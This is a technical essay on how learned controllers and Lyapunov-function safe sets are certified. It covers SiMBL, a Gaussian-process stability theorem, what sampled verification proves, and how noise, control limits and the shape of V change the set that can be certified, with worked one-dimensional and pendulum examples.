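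In a simple one-dimensional example, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and adds an unknown error of at most r. The example uses V = x², omits ℓ, and places the grid between −1 and 1. V is certain not to rise only if 0.9|x| + r ≤ |x|, which means |x| ≥ 10r. States closer to the target fail because the error can push them outward by more than the controller pulls them in. With r = 0.02, 20 per cent of the grid states fail and the level rises, while with r = 0.06, 60 per cent fail and the level falls. V is lowest at the target, so any level set that contains passing states also contains the failing ones in the middle. With r = 0.06, every state in the set fails once the level l drops below 0.36.

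In this example, a safe set exists even with the larger error. From any state between −1 and 1, the next state is within 0.96 of zero, so the state never leaves the interval. Training still shrinks the set because the loss penalizes every state without a decrease, including those within an ultimate bound around the target. The first part of the loss worsens this because it divides by V(x), so its penalty is largest near the target, where noise makes a decrease impossible.

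The example keeps V and the controller fixed. In SiMBL both can change, and a better controller may turn failing states into passing ones, so a large noise region makes collapse more likely but not certain. But recovery becomes harder as the set shrinks, because the controller learns only from states inside it. The part of V's loss that measures how badly the condition fails is also computed only from those states. A state outside the set contributes only a pass or a fail, which gives no direction for improving the controller there.

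An inaccurate mean prediction can have the same effect, since a next state wrongly predicted to be uphill makes D positive. Gallieri and colleagues name these two causes. Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that even with known dynamics and no noise, training V and the controller together from random initial weights often fails to converge. They therefore train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator first, then fit V to that controller, and then train both together. During training they also search for the states with the worst violations and add them to the data.

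### The Gaussian-process theorem

Berkenkamp and colleagues reach a worst-case condition by proof. They assume that the true dynamics f are deterministic and Lipschitz continuous, and that the controller is too. Their coverage assumption, written out, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖₁ ≤ β σ(x, u)

for all states, all inputs and every amount of data. Here μ is the predicted next state itself, σ is the sum of the standard deviations of its components, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute errors of the components.

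Let L_V be the Lipschitz constant of V, the most that V can change per unit of distance. If the prediction is off by at most βσ, then V of the true next state is off by at most L_V times that. It therefore lies in the interval

V(μ(x, u)) ± L_V β σ(x, u).

U(x) denotes the upper end. It covers every error within the limit, in every direction, so checking corners is unnecessary and V does not have to be convex. If U(x) < V(x) at every state in a level set, the downhill argument applies to the real system.

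There are infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Their Theorem 2 requires

U(x) < V(x) − L τ, where L = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V,

at every grid point in the level set. L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the controller. To see where L comes from, move from a grid point to a state at most τ away. The control input changes by at most L_π τ, so the next state changes by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and V of the next state by at most L_V times that. V of the current state changes by at most L_V τ. The one-step change in V therefore differs between the two states by at most Lτ, and if it is below −Lτ at the grid point, it is negative at the other state as well. When the condition holds at all the grid points, every trajectory that starts in the level set stays there and converges to the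 target, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The condition cannot hold very close to the target, where V(x) is smaller than Lτ and U(x) would have to be negative. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that an initial controller already stabilises a small region there, and count the condition as satisfied in that region from the start. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from their check, so they cannot prove convergence to the target itself.

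### What the two margins cost

The theorem subtracts two margins from the decrease that the model predicts. The first, L_V β σ, accounts for model uncertainty and shrinks as data accumulate. The second, Lτ, accounts for the gaps between grid points, and only a finer grid or smaller Lipschitz constants can reduce it.

The two margins together must be smaller than the decrease in V over one time step, which may be small. Suppose L_V and L_f are 1 and the controller's gain makes L_π equal to 10, so that L is 12. If V falls from 0.5 by one per cent in a step, the decrease is 0.005, and τ must be below about 0.0004 even for a perfect model. That requires about 25 million grid points for two state variables between −1 and 1, and about 10¹⁶ for four. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this growth with dimension and suggest refining the grid only where necessary.

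A single Lipschitz constant for the whole state space can also be very pessimistic. For V = x² between −1 and 1, the steepest slope is 2. If the predicted next state from x = 0.1 is 0.08, with an error of at most 0.01, the largest possible next value of V is 0.09² = 0.0081, below the current value of 0.01. With a slope of 2, however, the interval's upper end is 0.0064 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.0264, so the check fails even before the grid margin is added. Using the steepest slope between 0.07 and 0.09, which is 0.18, lowers the upper end to 0.0082, and the check passes. Berkenkamp and colleagues use local constants for V in their experiment for this reason, and the guarantee still holds.

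The experiment uses a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The Gaussian process starts from a linearised physical model that underestimates the mass and omits friction, and learns the remaining error from data. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. V is the controller's expected future cost, which falls along trajectories when every state away from the target has a positive cost. The algorithm collects each data point inside the region it has already certified, where the model's predictions are most uncertain. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

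Gallieri and colleagues needed far more data, between 10,000 and 100,000 points. The comparison is uneven because their model started with almost no physics and they did not choose the most informative states.

The experiment also departs from the theorem because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical β too conservative and fixed it at 2. They describe this as a high-probability condition at each state separately, whereas Theorem 2 needs the error limit to hold at all states at once. The certified region lay inside the true one, which is good evidence for this pendulum, but the theorem's 1 − δ guarantee does not apply to that result. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, later extended the confidence intervals from single steps to whole predicted trajectories and tested the method on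 an inverted pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart.

### A heuristic and a conditional proof

With Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, poor training makes the certified region smaller but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. After each update of the controller, the algorithm looks for the largest level at which every grid point passes. If the new region is smaller, the previous controller is still available with its own certificate. A false assumption, however, can invalidate the proof. L_f limits how steeply the real system can change, and no finite set of measurements can show that the system stays within that limit between them. Such measurements can't prove that the error limit βσ holds either.

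SiMBL's training gives no guarantee even if the forward model is perfect. The loss averages over grid states and random shifts, with V evaluated at a few corners, so it can be low despite individual violations. The loss also makes no allowance for states between the grid points, so Gallieri and colleagues test the trained controller and set again on randomly drawn states. In return, the method needs no Lipschitz constants, and its corner check does not assume the steepest slope in every direction, so it can accept sets that Theorem 2 would reject. *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control* (Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that shares four authors with SiMBL, uses a learned Lyapunov function to score the end of a short plan and proves theorems about stability under model uncertainty.

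## What a sampled verification proves

To check the trained controller and candidate set, Gallieri and colleagues draw fresh random states from the set, advance each by one step, and check whether V rises for any of them. They say this verifies the set "formally", with high probability. The conclusion a pass supports depends on how they search, how many states they draw, and whether the step comes from the forward model or the real system.

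### The search over two levels

Because V may rise within the ultimate bound, SiMBL's Algorithm 2 uses two levels of V. Two fractions between 0 and 1, an outer one l_u and an inner one l_l, scale the trained level l. They divide the states with V(x) ≤ l_u · l into a core, where V(x) ≤ l_l · l, and a ring around it. For each pair of fractions, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw N states uniformly from the ring, along with random values of the model's error. If V rises in any of the resulting steps, reject the pair.
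2. Draw N states uniformly from the core. If any step from them ends above the outer level l_u · l, reject the pair.
3. If neither check has found a violation, return "safe" with this pair.

The search starts with l_u = 1 and l_l = 0. It raises l_l in fixed steps until it reaches l_u, then lowers l_u by one step and starts again from l_l = 0. It stops at the first pair that passes, so it favours the largest outer set and, within that, the smallest core. If every pair fails, the output is "Verification failed", and Gallieri and colleagues continue collecting data with the previous safe controller.

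If both conditions hold at every state, the outer set is invariant, because V cannot rise from the ring and can rise from the core only as far as the outer level. In the earlier one-dimensional example, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and adds an error of at most 0.06, with V = x². Training shrank the set there because V can rise wherever |x| is below 0.6. Suppose l is still 1 and the search moves in steps of 0.1. With enough samples, the pairs with l_l from 0 to 0.3 fail because their rings include states with V below 0.36, where V can rise. At l_l = 0.4 the ring begins at |x| = 0.632, and a step from there or from the core ends at most 0.629 from zero. The algorithm returns l_u = 1 and l_l = 0.4, so it accepts the whole interval from −1 to 1.

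The check in the ring is weaker than the training condition. It accepts a step that leaves V unchanged, while training required V to fall by at least ℓ. Passing this check is enough to keep the state in the set, but SiMBL's definition of safety also requires the state to return to the target.

The core can be smaller than the true ultimate bound, although Gallieri and colleagues use it as an estimate of that bound. The second check allows a state to jump from the core almost to the outer edge. Even if V then decreases at every step until the state returns to the core, the state can make the same jump again. A true ultimate bound therefore has to include every state that one step can reach from the core. In the one-dimensional example, no step from the core leaves it, so the core and the ultimate bound are the same.

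### How a sample can cover a region

Algorithm 2 descends from a method that does prove its condition at every state. In *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, Bobiti and Lazar take a function F that must not be positive, such as the change in V over one step, and evaluate it at one point x_s in each box. For a continuous F, that point settles the matter for its whole box if

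F(x_s) ≤ −(a r + b).

Here r is the half-width of the box, a is the steepness of F at x_s, and b is the most that the curvature of F can add. F can rise by at most a r + b between x_s and any other point in the box, so it stays at or below zero throughout. A further term allows for jumps where the system is discontinuous.

Without noise, the one-dimensional system gives F(x) = 0.81x² − x² = −0.19x². For a box centred on 0.5 with half-width 0.05, F is −0.0475 at the centre and the required margin is about 0.010, so the box passes. A box of the same size centred on 0.1 fails even though V falls everywhere in it, because F is only −0.0019 at the centre and the margin is 0.0024. If that box is split in two, both halves pass. Bobiti and Lazar automate this by splitting only the boxes that fail. In one example with two state variables, they needed 2,012 sample points, compared with 3,191 for an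 earlier version that used only square boxes.

As with Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid, the condition cannot hold very close to the target, so checking the boxes certifies a region with a hole in the middle. Bobiti and Lazar fill the hole with a level set of a second Lyapunov function, obtained by linearising the system near the target. If they cannot find one, they can still prove safety by showing that a single step from the hole always lands in the hole or in the certified region around it. The second check in Algorithm 2 is a sampled version of this test.

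The proof requires the system's equations to calculate a and b, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) doesn't need the equations and places samples densely only where the proof requires it, but it still needs a Lipschitz bound for each region. SiMBL extends the probabilistic version of the method, from Bobiti's *Sampling–driven stability domains computation and predictive control of constrained nonlinear systems* (2017), by searching for an ultimate bound and sampling the model's error.

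Without a bound on how fast F can change, the condition can hold at a sampled state and fail at the states next to it. Random samples can still bound the fraction of the region that violates the condition, but they cannot show where a violation might be.

### What 5,000 passing samples show

Let ε be the share of the sampled region, by volume, in which the condition fails. One uniform draw misses that part with probability 1 − ε, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N. If ε is larger than 1 − δ^(1/N), the chance that all N samples pass is less than δ. After N passes, one can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

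ε ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

For 5,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the violating share is about 0.06 per cent. The confidence describes the procedure, so if the true share were larger than this bound, fewer than one check in twenty would pass. If the condition fails in only 0.01 per cent of the region, all 5,000 samples miss the violations 61 per cent of the time.

The formula does not include the number of state variables, so bounding the violating share at 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 samples whether the system has two state variables or ten. A bound ten times smaller takes about ten times as many.

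The formula holds only if the samples played no part in choosing the set. The 10,000 grid states that SiMBL used for training could not replace the 5,000 random ones, because training reduced the violations at exactly those grid states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) does use its samples to fit part of a neural certificate, and so requires

N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε,

where d is the number of quantities being fitted. With 100 of them, a bound of 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes about 206,000 samples instead of 2,995.

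Searching over levels also weakens the bound. Algorithm 2 draws new samples for every pair, but each new pair is another chance to pass by luck. A step of 0.01 gives 5,151 pairs. The chance that any bad pair passes is at most the sum of the separate chances (the *union bound*), so each pair may use only δ/5,151 of the permitted error. The bound on ε then becomes

1 − (0.05/5,151)^(1/5,000) ≈ 0.23 per cent.

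It rises only about fourfold because the number of pairs enters through a logarithm.

Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, correct for a similar choice. They simulate trajectories from random starts and take the states that remain within the constraints for k steps, where k is the first step at which the number of surviving samples stops falling. Because the same samples determine k and test the result, the upper bound on the chance of accepting a bad set is (1/ε)(1 − ε)^N, or about 0.19 per cent with 5,000 samples. They remove the factor 1/ε by following every trajectory until it is clear whether it will ever leave. In practice, they stop after a long time and assume that the remaining trajectories stay.

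Algorithm 2 rejects a pair after a single failing sample. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead uses a binomial formula that allows for k failures. One failure among 5,000 samples would give a bound of about 0.09 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and five would give about 0.21 per cent. This is useful when some unsafe share is tolerable. It helps less with an invariant set, since a single state that leaves the set is enough to disprove invariance. (A state at which V rises without leaving the set does not disprove it.)

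### A small share can affect every trajectory

Wang and Jungers call a set *ε-almost-invariant* if the states in it that leave in one step make up at most a fraction ε of the sampled space. Samples that pass the check support this property but do not prove that the set is invariant, because the downhill argument needs the condition to hold at every state a trajectory visits, and trajectories do not visit states uniformly.

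Suppose the safe set is a disc with the target at its centre. A smaller disc around the target, with 2.4 per cent of the radius, has about 0.06 per cent of the area. Every trajectory that converges to the target enters the small disc. If the controller drives the state out of the safe set from there, all of these trajectories eventually fail, yet a check with 5,000 uniform samples has about a 5 per cent chance of passing.

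A region with a small share of the volume can still be wide if the set has many dimensions. In two dimensions, a square patch with 0.06 per cent of the area of a square set is 2.4 per cent as wide as the set. In ten dimensions, a cubic patch with the same share of the volume is 48 per cent as wide, so the undetected region can extend across nearly half the range of every variable. The formula gives the same percentage in both cases.

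Testing whole trajectories avoids part of this problem. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, draw random starting states, follow each one for a fixed number of steps, and count the runs that become unsafe. In their two-variable example, 1,000 safe runs of 100 steps show, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, that at most 1.1 per cent of starting states lead to an unsafe run within 100 steps. A dangerous patch near the target would show up in every run that reached it. When they also used the runs to train a certificate, the bound for that certificate was looser, at 4.4 per cent on average.

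Ruling out all unsafe starts takes far more samples than bounding the risk of one. Rickard and colleagues compared their approach with an earlier method on a two-variable motor. The earlier method, which uses Lipschitz constants, needed 257,149 samples to guarantee with 99 per cent confidence that every start is safe. Their approach could bound the risk at 1 per cent, with the same confidence, using 1,000 trajectories. On a four-variable system, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given the earlier method no useful confidence.

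Samples alone do not guarantee safety for all future times. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider systems with known equations and random disturbances within known limits. They prove that no starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever unless the safe region contains a robust invariant set. They compute such a set from the equations and the disturbance limits, and use samples only to bound the probability of reaching it safely within a finite time.

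### Sampling the model's error

When Algorithm 2 runs on the forward model, it has to sample the model's error as well as the state. It draws each component of the error uniformly between −σ̄ and σ̄ and multiplies it by the predicted standard deviation Σ. Gallieri and colleagues use one draw for the entire batch of states to save computation, but they acknowledge that sharing the draw violates the assumption behind the sampling.

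Suppose that V rises at every state when the error pushes the arm to the right, and falls when it pushes the arm to the left. A single shared draw points left half the time, and all 5,000 states then pass. Adding more states does not lower that 50 per cent chance of missing the problem, but a separate draw for each state would almost certainly reveal it. The listing of Algorithm 2 shows N draws, each applied to every state. On that reading the check would also find this violation, but the 25 million pairs formed from 5,000 states and 5,000 draws would not be independent samples.

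The check also draws errors from a different region than the one used in training, which evaluated V at the corners of a diamond. The check samples the box around that diamond. With two state variables, half of the draws fall outside the diamond, and with ten, the diamond fills less than a millionth of the box. A set that meets the condition throughout the diamond can therefore fail the check because of errors outside it, although the random shifts during training expose the controller to some of these. The check is more lenient in another way, because the worst error is often near a corner of the box and few draws land there. With two variables, only 0.25 per cent of draws have both components in the last tenth of the way from the centre to a given corner.

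Gallieri and colleagues say that the resulting certificate has the form of their chance constraint, with a failure rate ε that falls as the number of samples grows. But the chance constraint applies to each state separately, and the sampled check bounds only an average over states. If V always rises in a patch covering 0.05 per cent of the area, the average can be within the 0.06 per cent bound even though every state in the patch violates the chance constraint. The average is also weighted incorrectly for a Gaussian error, because the check draws errors uniformly. With σ̄ = 3, a third of the uniform draws for each component are more than two standard deviations from zero, compared with about 5 per cent of Gaussian draws.

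### The check on the pendulum

These difficulties with sampled errors did not affect the reported experiment, because Gallieri and colleagues ran the check on the pendulum simulator itself. They tested a "nominal" and a "robust" safe set with 5,000 samples. When training on the exact equations, they had kept the parameters from the round with the lowest Lyapunov loss to give verification the best chance of success.

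The levels passed at the first attempt, so there was no need to search for a smaller outer set or an ultimate bound. The first pair is l_u = 1 and l_l = 0, so V did not rise at any sampled state in the entire candidate set, and the core was only the target. Since there was no search, the correction for 5,151 pairs is unnecessary. If each set had its own 5,000 independent samples, V rises in at most 0.06 per cent of each set, with 95 per cent confidence in each bound separately, or in at most 0.07 per cent of each set, with 95 per cent confidence that both bounds hold.

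The simulator adds no model noise, so the check used neither σ_w nor σ̄. The maximum noise scale had already affected the robust set during training by helping to determine V, the level and the controller. A pass on the simulator needs no assumption about coverage, and would be just as valid if the forward model's error estimates were badly wrong.

A verified set also lets the system collect more data. At each step, an optimiser chooses a control input that leads towards states where the model is uncertain, while keeping the worst predicted value of V below the verified level. In one run of 50,000 steps, this strategy covered about 67 per cent of the area that a partly random strategy covered in 50 runs of 1,000 steps. Gallieri and colleagues report that the strategy continued to explore safely, and they state their two safety theorems for this kind of controller.

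### The one-step theorems

Theorem 1 says that if the current state is in the safe set, the probability that the next state is also in it equals

(1 − ε_M)(1 − ε_p).

The first factor is the coverage, and the second is the probability that the safe set is invariant for the model with its errors cut off at σ̄. Gallieri and colleagues say this probability depends on the number of verification samples.

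The formula is based on the fact that the next state is safe if the predicted region contains it and lies entirely in the safe set. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because near the target the true next state can be well inside the safe set even when the prediction misses. The equality sign should therefore be "at least".

Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the two conditions are independent. They may not be, since both could fail where the model has little data. Without independence, the guaranteed probability is 1 − ε_M − ε_p. If both probabilities are 0.99, this lowers the result from 0.9801 to 0.98, so the assumption makes little difference when ε_M and ε_p are small.

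The meaning of ε_p matters more. Once the model, controller and set are fixed, the set is either invariant for the model or not. The sampled check gives an upper bound on the share of states in the set that violate the condition, and a confidence in that bound. Neither is the probability that the set is invariant. If ε_p is the violating share, the theorem holds only for a current state drawn at random from the set, although it is stated for any state in the set. From a violating state, the system might be certain to leave the set at the next step. If 1 − ε_p is instead the confidence that no state violates the condition, no finite number of samples can provide it without a further assumption, such as a Lipschitz bound.

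Passing samples do support a weaker guarantee. If the check tests every error in the predicted region at each sampled state, and ε_M is the average rate of missed predictions over the same set, then with confidence 1 − δ, a state drawn uniformly from the set has a next state in the set with probability at least 1 − ε_M − ε. Here ε is the bound from the samples. If coverage were 99 per cent (ε_M = 0.01), 5,000 passing samples would put this probability at about 98.9 per cent or higher. The guarantee covers only one step, because the next state is no longer uniformly distributed.

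Theorem 2 removes Theorem 1's condition that the current state is in the safe set. Its lower bound is the probability from Theorem 1 multiplied by the probability that the current state is in the set. For example, if these are 98 and 90 per cent, the bound is about 88 per cent. The bound follows from Theorem 1 because the chance of entering the set from outside can only add to the probability. Theorem 2 also includes an equality that replaces the safe set with the larger set of states from which some input brings every predicted next state into the safe set. The equality does not follow from Theorem 1, which covers only states already in the safe set, but the lower bound does not depend on it.

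Both theorems also assume that the optimiser solves its problem perfectly and never violates the limit on V. In the experiments, Gallieri and colleagues alternated between gradient steps that improve the input and gradient steps that search for the worst error, and they replaced the strict limit with a log barrier.

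## How the noise scale changes the set that can be certified

Theorem 1 gives a probability of staying in the safe set, but not its size. Gallieri and colleagues do not calculate how much the set shrinks as σ̄ or σ_w increases, but the calculation is short for a system with one state variable.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine and its controller together follow

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.2x(t)³ + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ r.

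The target is x = 0, and V = x². The number r is the largest error in one step that the safety condition must withstand. In SiMBL's terms,

r = σ̄ · σ_w · dt,

if the forward model reports its largest possible standard deviation at every state.

Without the error w, the state moves towards the target from any start with |x| below 1 and away from it from any start with |x| above 1. The certified set is therefore |x| < 1. With the error, the worst case is a push of size r away from the target, and V still falls if

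0.2(|x| − |x|³) > r.

The left side is the distance by which the controller brings the state closer to the target in one step. It is zero at the target, rises to 0.077 at |x| = 0.577, and returns to zero at |x| = 1. V is certain to fall only where this distance exceeds r. For r below 0.077, this happens over a range of |x| whose upper end is the edge of the certified set and whose lower end is the ultimate bound.

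At r = 0.03, the edge of the certified set is at 0.914 and the ultimate bound is at 0.154. Doubling r to 0.06 moves them to 0.786 and 0.339, so the certified set loses about a seventh of its width, while the region in which the state may keep moving more than doubles. At r = 0.075 they are at 0.651 and 0.500. They meet at 0.577 when r is just below 0.077. Above that value of r, there is no state at which V is certain to fall, so the edge jumps from 0.577 to zero.

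Choosing a different V would not help when r is above 0.077. If the error is +r at every step, x increases from every state between −1 and 1 until it passes 1, and beyond 1 the state diverges even without noise. At r = 0.08, a system that starts at the target takes more than 80 steps to pass 1, with the error at its positive maximum at every step. A model error that repeats could stay at its maximum that long, but independent noise almost never would, which is why certificates that average over the noise can accept larger values of r.

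### The largest decrease

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives a general form of this condition. It is a tutorial on α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's output over whole boxes of inputs. Suppose that each step reduces V by at least a fraction κ, and that the disturbance then adds at most v. At the edge of the level set V ≤ ρ, one step removes at least κρ and adds at most v. The state therefore stays in the set if

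v/κ ≤ ρ.

For the cubic system, take V = |x|, which has the same level sets as x². Within a distance ρ of the target, the controller reduces |x| by at least the fraction κ = 0.2(1 − ρ²), and the error adds at most r. The condition becomes r ≤ 0.2(ρ − ρ³), as before. The product κρ is small when ρ is near 0, and also when ρ is near 1 because κ is then close to zero, so it is largest in between. As the noise grows, the certified set shrinks gradually, and it disappears once the noise exceeds the largest decrease the controller can produce.

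Other systems can also change suddenly in this way. *Topological bifurcations of minimal invariant sets for set-valued dynamical systems* (2011) studies minimal invariant sets, which are invariant sets that contain no smaller invariant set, in a class of systems that includes those with bounded noise. It proves, under mild assumptions, that when varying a parameter changes the topology of such a set, the set either appears all at once or abruptly becomes much larger. In the cubic system, the minimal invariant set is the interval inside the ultimate bound. Lowering r past 0.077 makes an interval 1.15 wide appear all at once.

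The size of a certified set is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to disappearing. At r = 0.07 the edge is at 0.714, so the set still has 71 per cent of its noise-free width, but raising σ_w by 10 per cent would eliminate it.

### Truncation level and time step

The truncation level σ̄ and the noise scale σ_w enter r as a product, so doubling either has the same effect on the certified set. But σ̄ also determines how much of the bell curve the safety condition covers. If σ_w · dt is 0.02 in the cubic example, the choice of σ̄ has these effects:

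| σ̄ | r | Share of Gaussian errors covered | Edge of certified set | Ultimate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 68% | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 95% | 0.879 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 99.7% | 0.786 | 0.339 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 99.99% | none | none |

Raising σ̄ from three standard deviations to four covers another 0.3 per cent of errors, but then no set can be certified. Gallieri and colleagues point out that raising σ̄ after the model is trained increases coverage but can make a controller harder to find. The percentages assume that the predicted standard deviation is correct. If it is half the true value, σ̄ = 4 covers only two true standard deviations.

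The effect of the time step dt on the certified set depends on how the model adds noise. In SiMBL, dt multiplies both the predicted rate of change and the error in that rate. Halving dt therefore halves both the predicted movement and the error per step, and the certified set stays about the same. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) adds the noise directly to the state after each step, with no factor of dt. With that kind of noise in the cubic system, halving dt would lower the largest movement toward the origin in one step to 0.038 and leave the noise bound r unchanged. The edge of the certified set at r = 0.03 would move from 0.914 to 0.786, and at r = 0.06 there would be no certified set. Noise levels from two papers are therefore comparable only if both are stated per step or both per unit of time.

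### Control limits

To see the effect of a weak motor, split the cubic system into a machine and a controller. The machine follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2x(t)³ + u(t) + w(t),

so it drifts away from the target by itself, and the controller applies u = −0.2x to pull it back. Now limit the control input to |u| ≤ 0.06. The controller reaches this limit at |x| = 0.3, where the decrease peaks at 0.055. Farther out the drift keeps growing but the pull does not. At r = 0.03 the edge is at 0.531 instead of 0.914, and at r = 0.06 the certified set is gone. A more forceful controller could use its full 0.06 closer to the target and tolerate slightly more noise. None could tolerate 0.06, because the drift is always outward.

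A similar estimate is possible for SiMBL's pendulum, if the arm is one metre long. The motor can just hold the arm at 60 degrees from upright, so it can produce an acceleration of about 8.5 radians per second squared. Any acceleration not needed to balance gravity is available to counter errors. With σ_w = 0.01 and an assumed σ̄ of 3, the controller must allow for acceleration errors of up to 0.19, and the motor can still hold the arm at 58 degrees. With σ_w = 0.1, the angle falls to about 42 degrees. When σ_w is above roughly 0.45, the assumed error exceeds the acceleration the motor can produce, so the motor cannot counter it even when the arm is upright. These limits are optimistic because they ignore errors in the angle and the restrictions that V and the learned controller impose, but they suggest that σ_w = 0.01 was a mild setting for this pendulum.

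### The shape of V

In one dimension, any V that rises equally on both sides of the target has the same level sets, so its exact shape does not affect which of them are invariant. In two dimensions the shape can decide whether any set passes. Take a system without noise in which

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t).

The state always converges to zero, but V = x₁² + x₂² certifies no set. A step from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.9) raises V from 2 to 2.77, and V also rises from every other state in the direction of (1, 1), at any distance from zero. With V = x₁² + 25x₂², the square root of V falls by at least 4.9 per cent at every step from every state, so the system can also tolerate some noise.

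Requiring a decrease of ℓ also lowers the noise that the condition tolerates. If V = x² in the cubic system has to fall by at least 0.1x² at each step, the largest r for which any state passes drops from 0.077 to 0.049. At r = 0.06 every state fails this stricter condition, even though the interval out to 0.786 is invariant. In SiMBL, ℓ depends on two matrices that the user chooses, one weighting the state and the other the control input. Gallieri and colleagues say that both matrices affect the size of the safe set, as do the architectures of V and the controller. They say that the method does not strictly need ℓ, but that the state weights can make the result more robust.

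### Errors that shrink near the target

The certified set's sudden disappearance in the cubic example depends on r being the same at every state. Suppose instead that the only error is in the control input, which may be weaker or stronger than intended by up to a fraction α. In the worst case, the controller's pull toward the target falls from 0.2|x| to 0.2(1 − α)|x|, and V decreases whenever 0 < |x| < √(1 − α). The edge of the certified set is at 0.866 for α = 0.25 and at 0.5 for α = 0.75, and it reaches zero only at α = 1. This case also has no ultimate bound around the target, because the error shrinks to zero with the input there.

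*Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) contains a two-variable example of this gradual behaviour. The state follows

x(t+1) = (cos‖x(t)‖² − w‖x(t)‖²) x(t),

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target and w is an unknown number between w_min = 1 and w_max = 2. With V = ‖x‖², the method starts from a certified level set, which it later tries to enlarge with a neural network. The starting level is the smaller of 1/w_min − ε, for a small ε, and −w_max + √(w_max² + 2). For w_max = 2 this is 0.45. The same formula gives 0.24 for w_max = 4 and 0.10 for w_max = 10, so the level keeps falling but never reaches zero. The effect of w is proportional to the cube of the distance from the target, so close to the target it is negligible.

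SiMBL's noise can behave either way, because the predicted standard deviation Σ varies with the state. Where Σ is well below σ_w, the error to compare with the decrease at that state is σ̄ · Σ · dt. If the data are densest around the target, Σ may be small there and close to σ_w near the edge. The ultimate bound can then be small even when uncertainty far from the data sharply reduces the outer edge. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* also lets the disturbance limit depend on the state, although it works in continuous time and does not learn that limit from data.

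### Measured effects

SiMBL's safe set grew with the data up to 90,000 points and then stopped growing, with σ_w fixed at 0.01 throughout. The growth fits the calculation above, since a lower Σ lowers the water level even when the cap on Σ stays the same. But without runs at other values of σ_w, no measurements support the remark by Gallieri and colleagues that a larger σ_w shrinks the set.

With every 10,000 points added, Gallieri and colleagues also doubled the standard deviation of the random variation in the starting states and inputs. Taken literally, the standard deviation for the starting state rises from 0.1 to 25.6 by the ninth batch, in units in which the angle ranges from −1 to 1. Late batches may have added little information about the region near upright, which could be one reason the set stopped growing. Gallieri and colleagues suggest that data from safe exploration might enlarge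 it further.

Xiong and Jagannathan compared only two noise levels. They verify a family of simple linear controllers and use it as a *shield*, which overrides a neural network when its next action might lead outside the verified states. Their systems are linear, and the noise at each step is bounded. For each step, they compute the region the state could have reached and a lower bound on the probability that the state is safe. For a pendulum over 500 steps, they could verify complete safety with noise up to 0.015. At 0.0175, about 17 per cent more, the lower bound on the probability of safety fell from 1 to 0.97, and safety violations during the shielded network's training rose from 0 to 13. Without the shield, there were 1,437 violations at the lower noise level and 1,890 at the higher one.

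The 0.97 is an average of the bounds for the 500 individual steps, not the probability that a whole run stays safe. The permitted probabilities of being unsafe add up to 0.03 × 500 = 15, and because this is above 1, it puts no useful limit on the chance of at least one violation. The full guarantee was lost between the two noise levels, as in the cubic example, but the average fell only slightly because it still counts the safe part of each region. In a second test, with a drone in changing wind, more noise also removed the full guarantee, and violations with the shield rose from 0 to 1,076.

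A more recent set of results shows how much other choices matter. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, certified regions for a pendulum under two kinds of uncertainty. In one test, an outside torque of up to 10 per cent of the motor's limit acted on the arm, and the certificate also had to limit how strongly this torque affected the state. In the other, the motor's torque could differ from the intended value by up to 25 per cent, and the certificate had to show stability. The certified areas, in units of radians times radians per second, were:

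| Method | Outside torque up to 10% of the limit | Motor torque uncertain by up to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Sine and torque limit replaced by simple bounds | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Direct check with α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| The same check after training V | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| The same check after training V and the controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The first two rows use the same controller and the same V, so the 51-fold increase in certified area in the first test comes only from changing the verification method. Training V enlarged the area by another 32 per cent, and training the controller as well enlarged it by a further 16 per cent.

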